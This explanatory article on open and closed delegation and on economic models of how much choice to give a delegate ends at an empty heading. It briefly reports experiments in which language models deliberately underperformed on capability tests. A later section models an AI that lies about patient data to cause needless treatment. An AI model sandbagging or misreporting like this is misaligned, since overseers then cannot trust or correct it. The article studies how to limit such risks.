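# Open and closed delegation of tasks, and the delegate's choice of plan

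## What a delegated task fixes and what it leaves open

In delegation, one party, the delegator, hands a task to another, the delegate. Either may be a person, an organisation or a computer program. In closed delegation, the delegator specifies the actions completely and the delegate only carries them out. In open delegation, the delegator lets the delegate choose some or all of the plan, or decide whether and when to act. Most requests fall between fully closed and fully open delegation, and the delegator decides each time, knowingly or not, how much to leave open.

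The terms come from research on software agents, programs that act on behalf of a user or another program. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that this research needed an explicit theory of delegation. Their reasons were that the usual notion of an agent already includes doing a task on someone's behalf, that an agent's autonomy depends on the kind and level of delegation it has received, and that cooperation requires one party to delegate a goal and another to adopt it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, cite this theory in a framework for AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running programs or sending messages. The framework covers people who delegate to AI agents, AI agents that delegate to one another, and AI agents that delegate to people.

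### The task as an action and a result

Suppose a manager has to bring a team of six to a meeting in Lisbon at nine on a Wednesday morning and asks an assistant to arrange it. The assistant will take actions, such as booking seats, that should result in six people being in the right room at nine. Falcone and Castelfranchi's 1999 symposium paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, defines a task as a pair τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the result it should bring about. Delegating τ means wanting another party to achieve it as part of one's own plan.

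A delegator may mention only an action or only a result, but on this account the task includes both. Someone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, since they would otherwise have no reason to want the action. If they delegate a result, they also delegate at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which.

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, dispute that a task must pair an action with a result. Their logic has separate operators for being responsible for an action and being responsible for a state of affairs, so a delegator can hand over an act without specifying its outcome, or an outcome without specifying the means. Adding a constraint can still tie the two together. The disagreement matters when the action succeeds but the result fails. If the assistant books the flight exactly as told and the airline then cancels it, the assistant has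 finished if the task was only the action, but half the task is still undone if it was a pair. Norman and Reed have the stronger argument about responsibility, because people do sometimes accept an act and nothing more. The pair still works well enough for describing how much a request leaves open, provided that either half may go unstated.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also use "delegation" more broadly than ordinary speech. In what they call weak delegation, one party counts on something that another will do anyway, with no request or agreement. If a manager orders no taxis because she knows that a colleague always hires a minibus at the airport, she has weakly delegated the transfer. Strict delegation rests on an agreement in which the delegate knows that the delegator relies on it and accepts the task. Questions about how to word a request arise only in strict delegation.

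### Four ways to ask for the same trip

The manager can put the request to the assistant at several levels of detail.

| The manager's request | What the manager has settled | What the assistant decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Book this flight and this hotel for the six people on this list." | The flight, the hotel and the travellers | Only the mechanics of making the bookings |
| "Book a flight that lands on Tuesday evening and a hotel near the meeting." | The kind of action, the time of arrival and the area | Airline, airport of departure, hotel |
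| "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night." | The place and the deadline | Also the means of travel, whether the six travel together, and where they sleep |
| "Make sure we are there on time." | The result alone | Also the day of travel, and whether and when to step in if something goes wrong |

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the top row "pure executive" delegation, in which the delegator expects the delegate only to execute one or more elementary actions. In the bottom row, the manager has specified the task minimally. "Book a flight that lands on Tuesday evening" falls between them because it names an abstract action that many bookings would satisfy, and the assistant has to choose one.

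In Falcone and Castelfranchi's definition, whether a delegation is open or closed depends on what each party believes about it, and those beliefs can differ. Suppose the manager names a hotel as an example of the right sort of place, but the assistant takes it as an order. The team ends up in that hotel, whatever it charges that week, because the assistant thought the task was closed when the manager thought it was open. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention such differences of interpretation as a source of misunderstanding and conflict.

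In *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, Doherty, Heintz and Landén (2011) describe a prototype, built at Linköping University in Sweden, that incorporates the distinction between open and closed delegation. It lets human operators and unmanned aircraft delegate tasks to one another, and they tested it in simulation and on aircraft. They add constraints, such as timing and resources, to the pair, making it a triple, (α, g, constraints). An aircraft can use much of its autonomy when it receives a goal, no plan and few constraints, but little when it receives a sequence of actions and many constraints.

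In the formal model, delegation requires the delegator to have the result, g, as a goal, and to believe that the delegate can do the task and that it depends on the delegate to do it. The delegate must also believe that it can do the task. In closed delegation, the delegate then commits to the given plan, α. In open delegation, it may replace α with its own plan, α′, provided it believes that α′ will bring about g and the delegator agrees that α′ is viable. How strongly the delegator insists on that agreement depends on how much autonomy it is willing to allow.

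The third element complicates the idea of a single scale, because constraints can close a task again without anyone dictating a plan. For example, "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night, by air, for under 150 euros a head" may leave exactly one flight. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish two properties that the four requests combine: the granularity of a request, meaning whether its objectives are fine or coarse, and the autonomy it grants in pursuing the sub-tasks. A manager who says "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night, and clear every booking with me first" has set a coarse objective but granted little autonomy. The assistant has to work out the parts of the job but is not allowed to settle any of them alone.

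### Which plan, and when to act

A delegator can leave open the plan, the occasion for acting, or both. The Lisbon requests differ mostly in how much of the plan the manager settles. Commands that leave the occasion open take a form that Falcone and Castelfranchi write as "If it is the case, then does x". For example, the manager might say, "Move us to an earlier flight if need be." The manager has settled what the assistant should do but not what would make it necessary, so the assistant has to decide what the condition is as well as check whether it is met.

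In "If the airline cancels the flight, book the next one", the manager states the condition in full. The delegate still has some discretion, Falcone and Castelfranchi observe in a footnote, because it tests the condition itself. The amount of discretion depends on the test. Reading a cancellation notice takes a moment, but "If a strike looks likely, book the train" requires the delegate to follow the news, judge what unions and airlines will do, and decide how likely a strike must be before it books. That work needs its own plan, and Falcone and Castelfranchi count this sort of delegation as open again.

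How much choice a task leaves about what to do is independent of how much it leaves about when to do it. "Book this flight whenever the price looks right" fixes the action but leaves the timing wide open, while "Send me a travel plan for the team at noon on Friday" fixes the time but leaves the delegate to work out the plan. A delegate may decide for itself when to carry out a task, responding to its surroundings rather than to a direct command. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this initiative *motu proprio* (of its own accord) and treat it as a further aspect of discretion. They distinguish it from unrequested help, which can bring the delegate into conflict with the delegator.

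Their paper defines a delegate as having discretion about a task to the extent that the delegator has left it some decision about the task. They observe that handing over a result always hands over other work too. They call this work meta-actions, meaning actions that concern the choice and conduct of other actions. A delegate that receives an open task must at least search for a plan and apply it, and often it must choose between several plans.

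In the Lisbon case, the manager who says "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night" is asking the assistant to look up flights and trains, compare them, and choose one. Comparing them requires some view of what matters. A departure at six in the morning may save the company 900 euros but deprive six people of half a night's sleep, and the assistant has to decide whether the saving is worth it. The manager has delegated that decision too, even if they never thought about it.

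### Why delegators leave things open

A manager may leave the planning of a trip to an assistant because the manager has other work, and planning the trip in detail takes nearly as long as booking it. The assistant may also know the booking systems when the manager does not. Falcone and Castelfranchi accept both reasons but argue that open delegation is also due to the delegator's ignorance about the world and how it changes. Part of a plan often needs local, up-to-date knowledge that the delegator lacks at the time of the request.

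Unlike the other reasons, ignorance of this kind cannot be removed by effort or expertise. An expert in air travel could spend Monday afternoon writing the assistant a detailed plan, but could not know which seats will be left on Tuesday morning or that fog will close the airport. Instructions for every case would have to cover events that nobody has thought of, and most of the work of writing them would go into cases that never arise.

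Falcone and Castelfranchi connect this with two kinds of dependence. A delegator is weakly dependent on a delegate if it could do the task itself but prefers not to. It is strongly dependent if it lacks something the task requires: local knowledge, expertise, the ability to react in time, or a physical skill that involves continuous adjustment. They expected software agents to be useful mainly when delegators are strongly dependent on them, more than for taking over boring and repetitive work. If they are right, the tasks most worth delegating are also those the delegator is least able to specify.

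They also hold that delegating actions to an autonomous agent "always requires some level of 'openness'", since the agent cannot avoid monitoring and adapting its own actions while it performs them. An assistant told to book a particular flight and hotel must still notice, without instruction from a manager, that the payment page has timed out, and judge whether to try again or first check that the card has not already been charged. The argument is sound, but it establishes only a minimum of openness, which can be very small. Closed delegation is therefore a limit that real requests approach, and it is still useful to describe one request as much more closed than another.

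Falcone and Castelfranchi's later claim is conditional and matters more in practice. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), they write that a delegator cannot fully specify a task if it is to exploit the delegate's local knowledge and local adaptation. A delegator might still specify nearly everything, but it would give up those benefits. The loss would be slight for a trip on a route with one daily flight, but considerable for a trip during a week of strikes.

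### Executive, planning and goal autonomy

"Autonomy" has two meanings in this theory. The first is self-sufficiency. A delegate is more autonomous in a task the less it depends on the delegator for the resources the task needs. An assistant with a company card is more autonomous in this sense than one who has to ask for each payment, however the task is worded. The second meaning concerns what the delegate may decide, and Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish three levels of it.

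- Executive autonomy: the delegate may decide nothing except how to carry out the plan it has received. "Book this flight and this hotel" grants this much.
- Planning autonomy: the delegate may choose or construct its own plan for a goal that the delegator has set, as with "Get the team to Lisbon by Tuesday night."
- Goal autonomy: the delegate may have or find goals of its own. An assistant with goal autonomy might decide that the company ought to fly less, and arrange a video call.

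They name goal autonomy but leave it out of their analysis. They study a delegate that wants to help, and focus on conflicts in which it tries to help more or better than the delegator asked. The 2000 paper also excludes the helper's personal interest, along with simple misunderstandings. This omission is large because the danger in giving more choice to a delegate that shares the delegator's aims is that it will choose badly by mistake, while a delegate with different preferences may choose well for itself, which is the case the economics of delegation deals with. Tomašev and colleagues judge that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda contrary to their users' instructions. But they also cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities, so the assumption that the delegate wants to help is not entirely safe for software either.

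Within these limits, a delegate's autonomy rises with the openness of the task, the number of decisions the delegator has handed over, and the amount of checking the delegator has given up. Checking is itself an action that may be assigned to someone or to no one. After asking for the trip, the manager can check the confirmations, leave that to the assistant, ask a third person to do it, or let them go unchecked. Often nobody says which of these applies, and it depends on the parties' roles or how they have worked together before. Two assistants with identically worded instructions may therefore have quite different degrees of autonomy, because one manager reads the confirmations and the other does not.

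### A plan that nobody knows in full

The trip is only one part of the manager's plan, which also includes an agenda, a presentation and perhaps dinner with a client. When a delegator hands over one part of a larger plan, the delegate need not know the other parts; Falcone and Castelfranchi call this partial delegation. If the delegation is also open, the delegator need not know the sub-plan that the delegate has chosen. The parties then collaborate on a plan "that nobody knows fully", although each part is known to at least one of them.

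Most joint work of any size is probably like this, and Falcone and Castelfranchi regard it as a source of flexibility. The assistant can switch the team from one flight to another without reopening the agenda, and the manager can rewrite the agenda without hearing about flights. The weakness is that the parts may conflict. For example, the assistant might choose a cheap fare that allows only cabin bags, while the manager decides that two of the team should bring a demonstration model in a large case. Each choice is sensible given what that person knows. Only someone who sees both will notice the problem, and that may not happen until check-in.

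Delegation in the Linköping system is recursive, so an aircraft that receives a task may pass parts of it to others unless the delegator has ruled that out. Each further step of open delegation adds a sub-plan that the original delegator does not see.

### Intelligence, predictability and trust

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a delegate's ability to plan has a drawback. The more intelligent and autonomous a delegate is, the less quickly and passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something the delegator did not expect. They offer reasoning but no measurements for this. Still, the drawback seems hard to avoid, because a delegate that solves problems is useful for finding solutions the delegator had not thought of.

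A delegate can depart from the delegator's expectations without failing at the task. If the assistant sends the team by train from Porto after a morning appointment there, the manager may be surprised and pleased. An unexpected plan does harm when other arrangements relied on the expected one, as when the manager has a driver waiting at Lisbon airport. Predictability is therefore more valuable to a delegator when much else depends on the details of how the delegate does the job than when only the result matters.

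To leave a plan open, a delegator has to trust the delegate with more than the final act. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the delegator must trust the delegate to find or build a plan, choose among the possible plans, commit to one and persist in it, assess or provide the resources and conditions the plan needs, and check its own performance. Intermediate levels of delegation arise when the delegator trusts the delegate with only some of these tasks. For example, a manager who thinks an assistant is good at finding flights but poor at weighing cost against comfort can ask for three options and make the choice herself.

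Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, give the idea a simple arithmetic. The degree of trust is a product of how certain the delegator is of several beliefs:

trust = certainty of opportunity × certainty of ability × certainty that the delegate will act

"Opportunity" means that circumstances will allow the action to succeed. The last factor is the certainty that the delegate intends to act multiplied by the certainty that it will persist. Suppose the manager is 0.9 certain that circumstances will allow the trip, 0.9 certain that the assistant can make a booking correctly, 0.95 certain that the assistant intends to act, and 0.95 certain that it will persist. Trust in the assistant for the closed request is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.73. If the manager is only 0.6 certain that the assistant can plan a whole trip, and nothing else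 changes, trust for the open request is about 0.49.

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is doubtful because an assistant who finds the task too hard is also more likely to give up. Castelfranchi and Falcone don't think the product alone settles the decision. They allow for a threshold of acceptable damage, so a delegator may refuse a risk whose worst outcome is intolerable, however improbable it is. They mainly argue that the delegator's certainty about each belief matters as well as the product. A delegator who is unsure of the assistant's ability has reason to train the assistant or narrow the request. Narrowing the request doesn't help when the uncertainty is about circumstances, but the delegator can try to change those, for example by buying refundable tickets.

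Too much trust leads to what Castelfranchi and Falcone call "too open delegation", in which the delegate has to make choices and plans that are beyond it. Too little trust leads the delegator to specify too much, which wastes the delegate's competence, intelligence and local information, and to spend time on checks that get in the way. More evidence about the delegate would help in both cases, but collecting it takes time and other resources. Castelfranchi and Falcone's rule is to keep collecting evidence until the effort of getting more would outweigh its value to the decision. A manager might start by asking a new assistant to plan a day trip for one person, which would do little harm if it went wrong and would give some idea of how the assistant plans.

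## Calculating how much choice to give the delegate

Castelfranchi and Falcone mostly assume that the delegate wants to help, so the dangers they see in open delegation are incompetence and surprise. Economists have calculated how much choice to give a delegate who knows more than the delegator but wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980), and later economists have mostly kept its structure and changed one assumption at a time.

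### A model with one number to choose

Suppose the manager in the Lisbon example wants the assistant to book the team's hotel. The right price for a room is between 100 and 200 euros, depending on which rooms are available near the meeting that week, and only the assistant will find out what it is. The assistant is also going on the trip and likes comfort, so he would always spend 20 euros more per room than the manager would if she knew the same facts. The manager can't pay him to give up this preference, so she can only decide in advance which prices to allow.

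Holmström's model has the same parts:

- The right action depends on a fact, t, which the delegate sees and the delegator does not. The delegator would like the action to equal t.
- The delegate would like the action to equal t + b. The distance b is the delegate's bias.
- Before the delegate learns t, the delegator announces a delegation set, meaning the set of actions from which the delegate may choose.
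- The delegate learns t and takes the permitted action closest to t + b.
- The delegator's loss is the square of the distance between the action and t, so an error twice as large costs four times as much.

A delegation set with a single action is closed delegation, as when the manager says "Book rooms at 150 euros." An unrestricted set is open delegation. Most of the interesting cases are in between, such as "Spend up to 180 euros."

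*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the version that Holmström solved, in which t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In the hotel example, 0 stands for 100 euros and 1 for 200 euros, so a bias of 20 euros is b = 0.2.

### A fixed action, full discretion and a cap

If the delegator fixes the action, her best choice is the middle of the range, 1/2, and her expected loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12. With full discretion, the delegate always takes t + b, which misses the delegator's ideal by b and gives her a loss of b². Full discretion is therefore better for her when b² is less than 1/12, or when b is below about 0.29. In the hotel example, the manager does better by letting the assistant spend freely than by fixing the price at 150 euros if the assistant's taste for comfort adds less than about 29 euros a room.

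The manager can do better than either by setting a cap, c. The delegate then takes t + b when that is below the cap, and takes c otherwise. The expected loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The term b²(c − b) covers the cases in which t is below c − b, where the cap does not bind and the delegate errs by b. The rest of the formula covers the cases in which the cap binds and the action is c, which ranges from b too high at t = c − b to 1 − c too low at t = 1. As the cap rises, the loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is zero at c = 1 − b, which is the best cap and gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

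*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the condition behind this result in a more general form. The best cap is the action the delegator would choose if she knew only that the cap was binding. In the uniform case, a cap of 1 − b binds when t is between 1 − 2b and 1, and the midpoint of that range is 1 − b.

| Bias b | Loss with the fixed action | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Share of cases in which the cap binds |
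|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 80% |

With a bias of 0.1, almost all of the benefit comes from letting the delegate choose, and little comes from the cap. With a bias of 0.4, full discretion loses nearly twice as much as the fixed action, but discretion under a cap of 0.6 still does slightly better than the fixed action. The delegate then chooses only between 0.4 and 0.6, because it never wants an action below 0.4. At a bias of 0.5, the best delegation set is the single action 1/2.

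A delegator who considers only the two extremes will therefore fix the action when the bias is between 0.29 and 0.5, even though she should allow a narrow range. But this mistake does little harm. At b = 0.4 it adds less than 0.009 to her expected loss, while giving the same delegate full discretion would add 0.085.

The size of the bias matters only relative to how much the delegator doesn't know. Suppose the manager knew that the right price was between 140 and 160 euros. The assistant's 20-euro bias would then be as wide as the whole range (b = 1), and the manager should fix the price at 150, even if she should give the same assistant some discretion when she knows less.

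These results don't depend much on squaring the errors. If the loss is the size of the error, the average loss is 0.25 with the fixed action and b with full discretion, so full discretion is better when b is below 0.25 instead of 0.29. The best cap is still 1 − b.

### A delegate who makes mistakes

So far the delegate has known t exactly. Now suppose it misjudges t by a random error that averages zero, has variance σ², and doesn't depend on t. Under full discretion, the delegator's loss becomes b² + σ². If an assistant has a bias of 0.2 and a typical error (σ) of 0.2, the manager's loss is 0.08, barely less than if she fixed the price. Her loss is about the same with an unbiased assistant whose typical error is 0.28.

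Bias and error both add to the loss, but they need different remedies. The manager knows which way the bias goes, so she can reduce it with a limit on one side. Errors go both ways, so a cap alone will not stop the assistant from booking something too cheap and miserable. The manager could add a floor, or she could reduce σ² by giving the assistant better information or training, though training would not reduce the bias.

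A delegate with poor judgement loses less if it knows its judgement is poor. An assistant who has seen only a few prices, and allows for that, will stay closer to the middle of the range. An unbiased delegate that makes this correction properly loses at most 1/12 on average, because at worst it has no information and chooses 1/2 itself. An unbiased delegate therefore does worse than a fixed instruction only if it is overconfident.

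### When a cap is the best limit

A manager could also forbid prices in the middle of the range, but in the uniform case this makes the outcome worse. If she forbids everything between 140 and 160 euros, an assistant who wants 145 takes 140 and one who wants 155 takes 160. These shifts cancel out on average, so the bias stays the same, but they add errors in both directions.

The argument relies on the facts being evenly spread. If low values of t are much more common than high ones, more of the affected cases fall just above the lower edge of the gap, and the gap pushes the action down more often than up. Ball and Gao show that an interval is still best for a delegate who knows the fact and has a constant bias b if the probability density of t falls at a proportional rate of less than 1/b everywhere. A smaller bias makes this condition easier to meet.

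The delegate's bias may also change with the fact. According to Ball and Gao's summary, Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that an interval is still best if the bias is not very sensitive to the fact, and that a set of just two actions is best if it is sensitive enough. For example, an assistant might want roughly the same hotel whatever the circumstances, with a preferred price that rises only from 145 to 155 euros as the right price rises from 100 to 200. If the manager gives this assistant full discretion, her loss is 0.068. If she allows only 125 and 175 euros, the assistant picks 125 when the right price is below 150 and 175 when it is above, and her loss falls to 0.021. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found the general conditions for an interval to be best and showed that they hold when the preferences of delegator and delegate are sufficiently aligned.

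Anesi and Seidmann changed a different assumption, that t can take any value in a range. They found that when t can take only a few values, the delegator should usually allow a short list of actions with gaps between them. Suppose the right price is either 100 or 200 euros, because there are only two kinds of hotel near the meeting, and the assistant's bias is 40 euros. If the manager allows only those two prices, then when the right price is 100, the assistant would like to spend 140 but settles for 100, since 200 is further away. The assistant picks the right price in both cases, which no cap would achieve.

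Their example is a jury, which may be tempted to compromise on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. A judge can remove that option by telling the jurors to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

Coarse information can help the delegator in the same way. Suppose the bias is again 20 euros, but the assistant can tell only whether the right price is above or below 150. If the manager allows 125 and 175 euros, an assistant who knows that the price is in the lower half wants to spend 145 on average, and so picks 125. The manager's loss is 0.021, lower than the 0.029 she could get with the best cap and an assistant who knew the exact price. The better-informed assistant would abuse the two-price list, for example by booking at 175 when the right price was 140.

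Anesi and Seidmann prove that a delegator prefers some less expert delegate to an expert with the same bias if there are at least four possible facts and the bias is neither very small nor very large. The result depends on the delegator knowing exactly which facts the delegate can't tell apart. Few managers know that much about an assistant, so the result is a weak reason to choose a less expert one.

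### The effort of finding out

Delegates often have to discover the facts a decision depends on, and how hard they try depends on whether their findings will affect it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, so the subordinate who made it has real authority without formal authority.

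In their model, the delegator and the delegate can each investigate a set of possible projects. The delegator learns which project is best with probability E, and the delegate with probability e. The delegate's favourite project is worth v to it, and the delegator's favourite is worth a smaller amount to it, βv. If the delegator keeps the right to decide, the delegate's search matters only when the delegator has learned nothing, so the delegate's return to searching is (1 − E)v. If the delegate has the right to decide, it can always act on what it finds. If it finds nothing, the delegator's favourite still goes ahead with probability E, so the return to searching is (1 − βE)v. This return is larger, so the delegate searches harder when it has the right to decide.

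The delegator pays for the extra effort with a loss of control, since she gets only a fraction α of the best project's value when the delegate picks its own favourite. Suppose that E is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that v is 1, and that the delegate's probability of success simply equals its return to searching. Keeping the decision gives e = 0.5, and giving it away raises e to 0.85. If α is 0.9, the delegator expects 0.725 of the best project's value when she keeps the decision and 0.84 when she gives it away. If α is 0.6, she expects 0.65 and 0.585, so she should keep it. The two are equal when α is about 0.71. (This leaves out the cost of her own search, and she would probably search less after giving the decision away.)

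Aghion and Tirole conclude that a delegator should keep decisions on matters she already knows very well, because the delegate's initiative then adds little. They also argue for delegating decisions that matter more to the delegate than to her, because the delegate will then accept the job on terms that are better for her. They describe a middle course, "contingent delegation", in which the delegate can act without approval and the delegator can reverse the decision only with great difficulty. She then steps in only when the stakes are high, and the delegate keeps most of its reason to search. Their evidence is mainly anecdotal, and field measurements of discretion in organisations provide a better test.

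Ball and Gao extend Holmström's choice among sets of actions to a delegate who starts out ignorant and can learn the fact by making an effort. An assistant who hasn't looked at any hotels would like to spend 170 euros, which is the middle of the range, 150, plus 20 for comfort. If the manager forbids prices around 170, this assistant must settle for a price that suits them less, which gives them a reason to look. Ball and Gao prove that when the bias is small enough, the best delegation set has a gap of this kind as well as a cap.

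They also found that, when the burden of effort on the delegate falls within a certain range, a delegator does better with a slightly biased delegate than with an unbiased one. She has to forbid the action that an uninformed delegate would prefer, and she loses less by forbidding it if she would prefer a different action when uninformed herself. A manager would need to know a good deal about the assistant's effort and preferences to place such a gap correctly. Setting the cap takes less information, and a manager who sets it slightly wrong loses little.

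### Asking for a report instead

The manager could keep the decision and ask the assistant what the right price is, but the assistant has a reason to exaggerate. If the manager takes each figure at face value, the assistant will add 20 euros to it. If she subtracts 20, the assistant will add 40, and she can soon learn nothing from exact figures.

The assistant can still credibly give the manager vaguer information, as Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982. With a bias of 10 euros, he can credibly report only whether the right price is below or above 130. The manager then sets 115 euros after a low report and 165 after a high one. When the right price is exactly 130, the assistant gains nothing by lying because he wants 140, which is halfway between the two. The manager's expected loss is 0.031, about three times the loss from full discretion. With a bias of 20 euros, her expected loss is 0.061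 if she asks for a report and 0.040 if she gives full discretion. From a bias of 25 euros upwards, no report is credible, so she has to fix the price without the assistant's information.

Dessein proved a general version of this comparison in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A delegator would rather hand over the decision than ask for a report, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the delegator worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

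The calculation assumes that the delegator keeps her word. An assistant might prefer rooms that cost 20 euros more than the manager would choose, and be allowed to spend up to 180. If the assistant books a room at 150, the manager can work out that the right price was 130, and she will be tempted to change the booking. If she does this once, the assistant will book at a higher price next time to allow for it. If she keeps correcting the bookings, they become no more than reports to a manager who makes the decision herself, and the assistant will exaggerate them as before.

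Dessein's result is less secure when the delegate's preferences differ from the delegator's only some of the time. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this case in a laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could ask the worker for a message and then decide, or let the worker choose from a list that the manager could shorten. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the probability that both want the same project is above 0.7, two if it is between about 0.52 and 0.7, and one if it is lower.

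Managers who delegated shortened the list of options as interests diverged. But whether they delegated or asked was not clearly related to how well interests were aligned, and many kept the decision. Keeping it was less of a mistake than the theory implies, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. Their messages therefore carried more information than the simplest equilibrium predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers may be enough to make telling the truth worthwhile even for calculating workers.

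Adding a third person can also reverse Dessein's result. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* proves that, for some degrees of conflict, a minister does better by hearing from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias than by delegating. This is because the senior official's filtering gives the junior less reason to distort information.

### A delegate whose aims are uncertain

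A delegator rarely knows the bias exactly. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4, an average of 0.2. Full discretion now loses 0.08, twice as much as with a known bias of 0.2, because squaring the bias gives more weight to the larger value. The best single cap is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², or about 0.72 instead of 0.8, with a loss of 0.044 instead of 0.029. Uncertainty about the delegate's aims is therefore a reason to narrow its choice, even when the best guess about those aims stays the same. The delegator may also be able to learn about the bias by offering the delegate a choice between different terms of discretion. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) works out when that is worthwhile.

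She may also have no idea how likely the different facts are. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. A fixed action of 1/2 can miss by as much as 0.5, for a loss of 0.25, while full discretion never loses more than b². They prove that if the delegator must announce one definite set, no set has a smaller worst-case loss than full discretion when b is at most 0.5, or than the fixed action when b is larger. When b is at most 0.5, Holmström's cap of 1 − b also keeps the action from missing by more than b. She can therefore set the cap without increasing her worst-case loss, and she will do better than under full discretion if the facts turn out to be evenly spread.

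He and colleagues improve on this by letting the delegator draw the set of permitted actions at random. Their best rule always permits a low default action, never permits the actions just above it, and usually permits an interval beyond that gap, with random ends. With a bias of 0.5, this rule cuts the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. With a bias of 0.2, it cuts the loss only from 0.040 to 0.039, so randomizing hardly seems worthwhile. More usefully, they show that the same rule is still best when the delegator knows only an upper limit on the bias.

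In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI system that may want to help or to do harm. A designer decides which patients receive a risky treatment, gaining 1 for each patient treated correctly and losing 1 for each treated needlessly. The designer controls which facts about patients the AI can use. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. It may lie, but its report must match what the designer already knows.

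Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment, and gives the AI a fact that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains an average of 0.4 per patient. At worst, the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment when none of them do. This report also matches the known overall rate of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats everyone in the larger group, and loses an average of 0.6 per patient. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and gain nothing. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile only if the designer gives the good outcome a weight of more than 0.6.

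The designer can reduce the danger by limiting how many patients the AI's report can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can only single out a group of 1%, it can lead to unnecessary treatment for at most 1% of patients, but it can also help at most 1%. Fudenberg and Liang's harmful AI is much worse than a delegate with a bias of b, because its objective is the opposite of the designer's and it has all the facts. Their worst case is useful for setting a limit on exposure, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary AI assistant will do.

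The delegator must also decide how broad a delegation to make. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) separate three properties of an AI system: the accuracy of its beliefs, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its reach (the actions available to it). They prove that a delegator should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if the system's values are nearly identical to her own and she would adopt its judgements on learning them, though much weaker conditions are enough for delegating a particular kind of decision.

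One example is a bet on whether it will rain. The delegator thinks rain has a 50% chance. The AI gives it 60% on days when it will certainly rain and 40% on days when it certainly won't, so its confidence is far too low. She should still let it decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price. At prices between 40% and 60% of the prize, it chooses correctly every time, and at other prices it does what she would have done. The same underconfident forecasts might lead to bad choices in a different decision.

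A more capable system will face different problems from the delegator's, which can count for or against delegation. It may reach better opportunities than she could, or get into high-stakes situations that she would never have met. The uniform model leaves this out, because the range of facts in it is the same whoever chooses.

### The cost of writing the instructions

Holmström's delegator announces a delegation set without effort, but a manager has to spend time writing instructions. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) studies the same problem in law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, sets out in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that to be worked out in each case. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and apply, so they make more sense when the same situation comes up often.

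If a detailed specification takes 60 minutes to write and saves 5 minutes per use, it must be used 12 times to make up for the time spent writing it. A company that sends someone to Lisbon every week should write a hotel policy for the trip, but a manager who books the trip once a year should not.

The calculation changes if the specification sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose it doesn't fit one use in ten, and each error takes 20 minutes to correct. That cuts the average saving by 2 minutes, to 3, so the specification now takes 20 uses to make up the time spent writing it. If hotel prices change so much that someone has to rewrite it after every 15 uses, it never makes up that time. A vague request also takes up time, including time spent on any questions the delegate asks during the work.

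Kaplow also separates how detailed a law is from when someone decides its content. A rule can be as simple as a speed limit, and a standard can require a judge to weigh a dozen circumstances. The same is true of requests. "Spend up to 180 euros" is a rule that takes five seconds to write, and in the uniform model it gives the manager most of the possible gain from limiting the assistant.

The closer the delegate's aims are to the manager's, the more detailed her instructions must be to do better than a simple cap. Suppose she can check the facts afterwards, and so can trust the assistant to follow instructions written by cases. If she divides the range of t into n equal bands and fixes an action for each, her loss is 1/(12n²): 0.021 for two bands, 0.0093 for three and 0.0052 for four. If she instead sets the best cap for an assistant with a bias of 0.2, she loses 0.029, so instructions with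 two cases are already better. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap loses her only 0.0087, and she would need four cases to improve on that.

In *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein examine delegation when a contract can list only a limited number of contingencies. They do so because a delegator who could write a contract covering every contingency would never gain by delegating, and would often lose.

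### Several choices at once, and choices nobody can list

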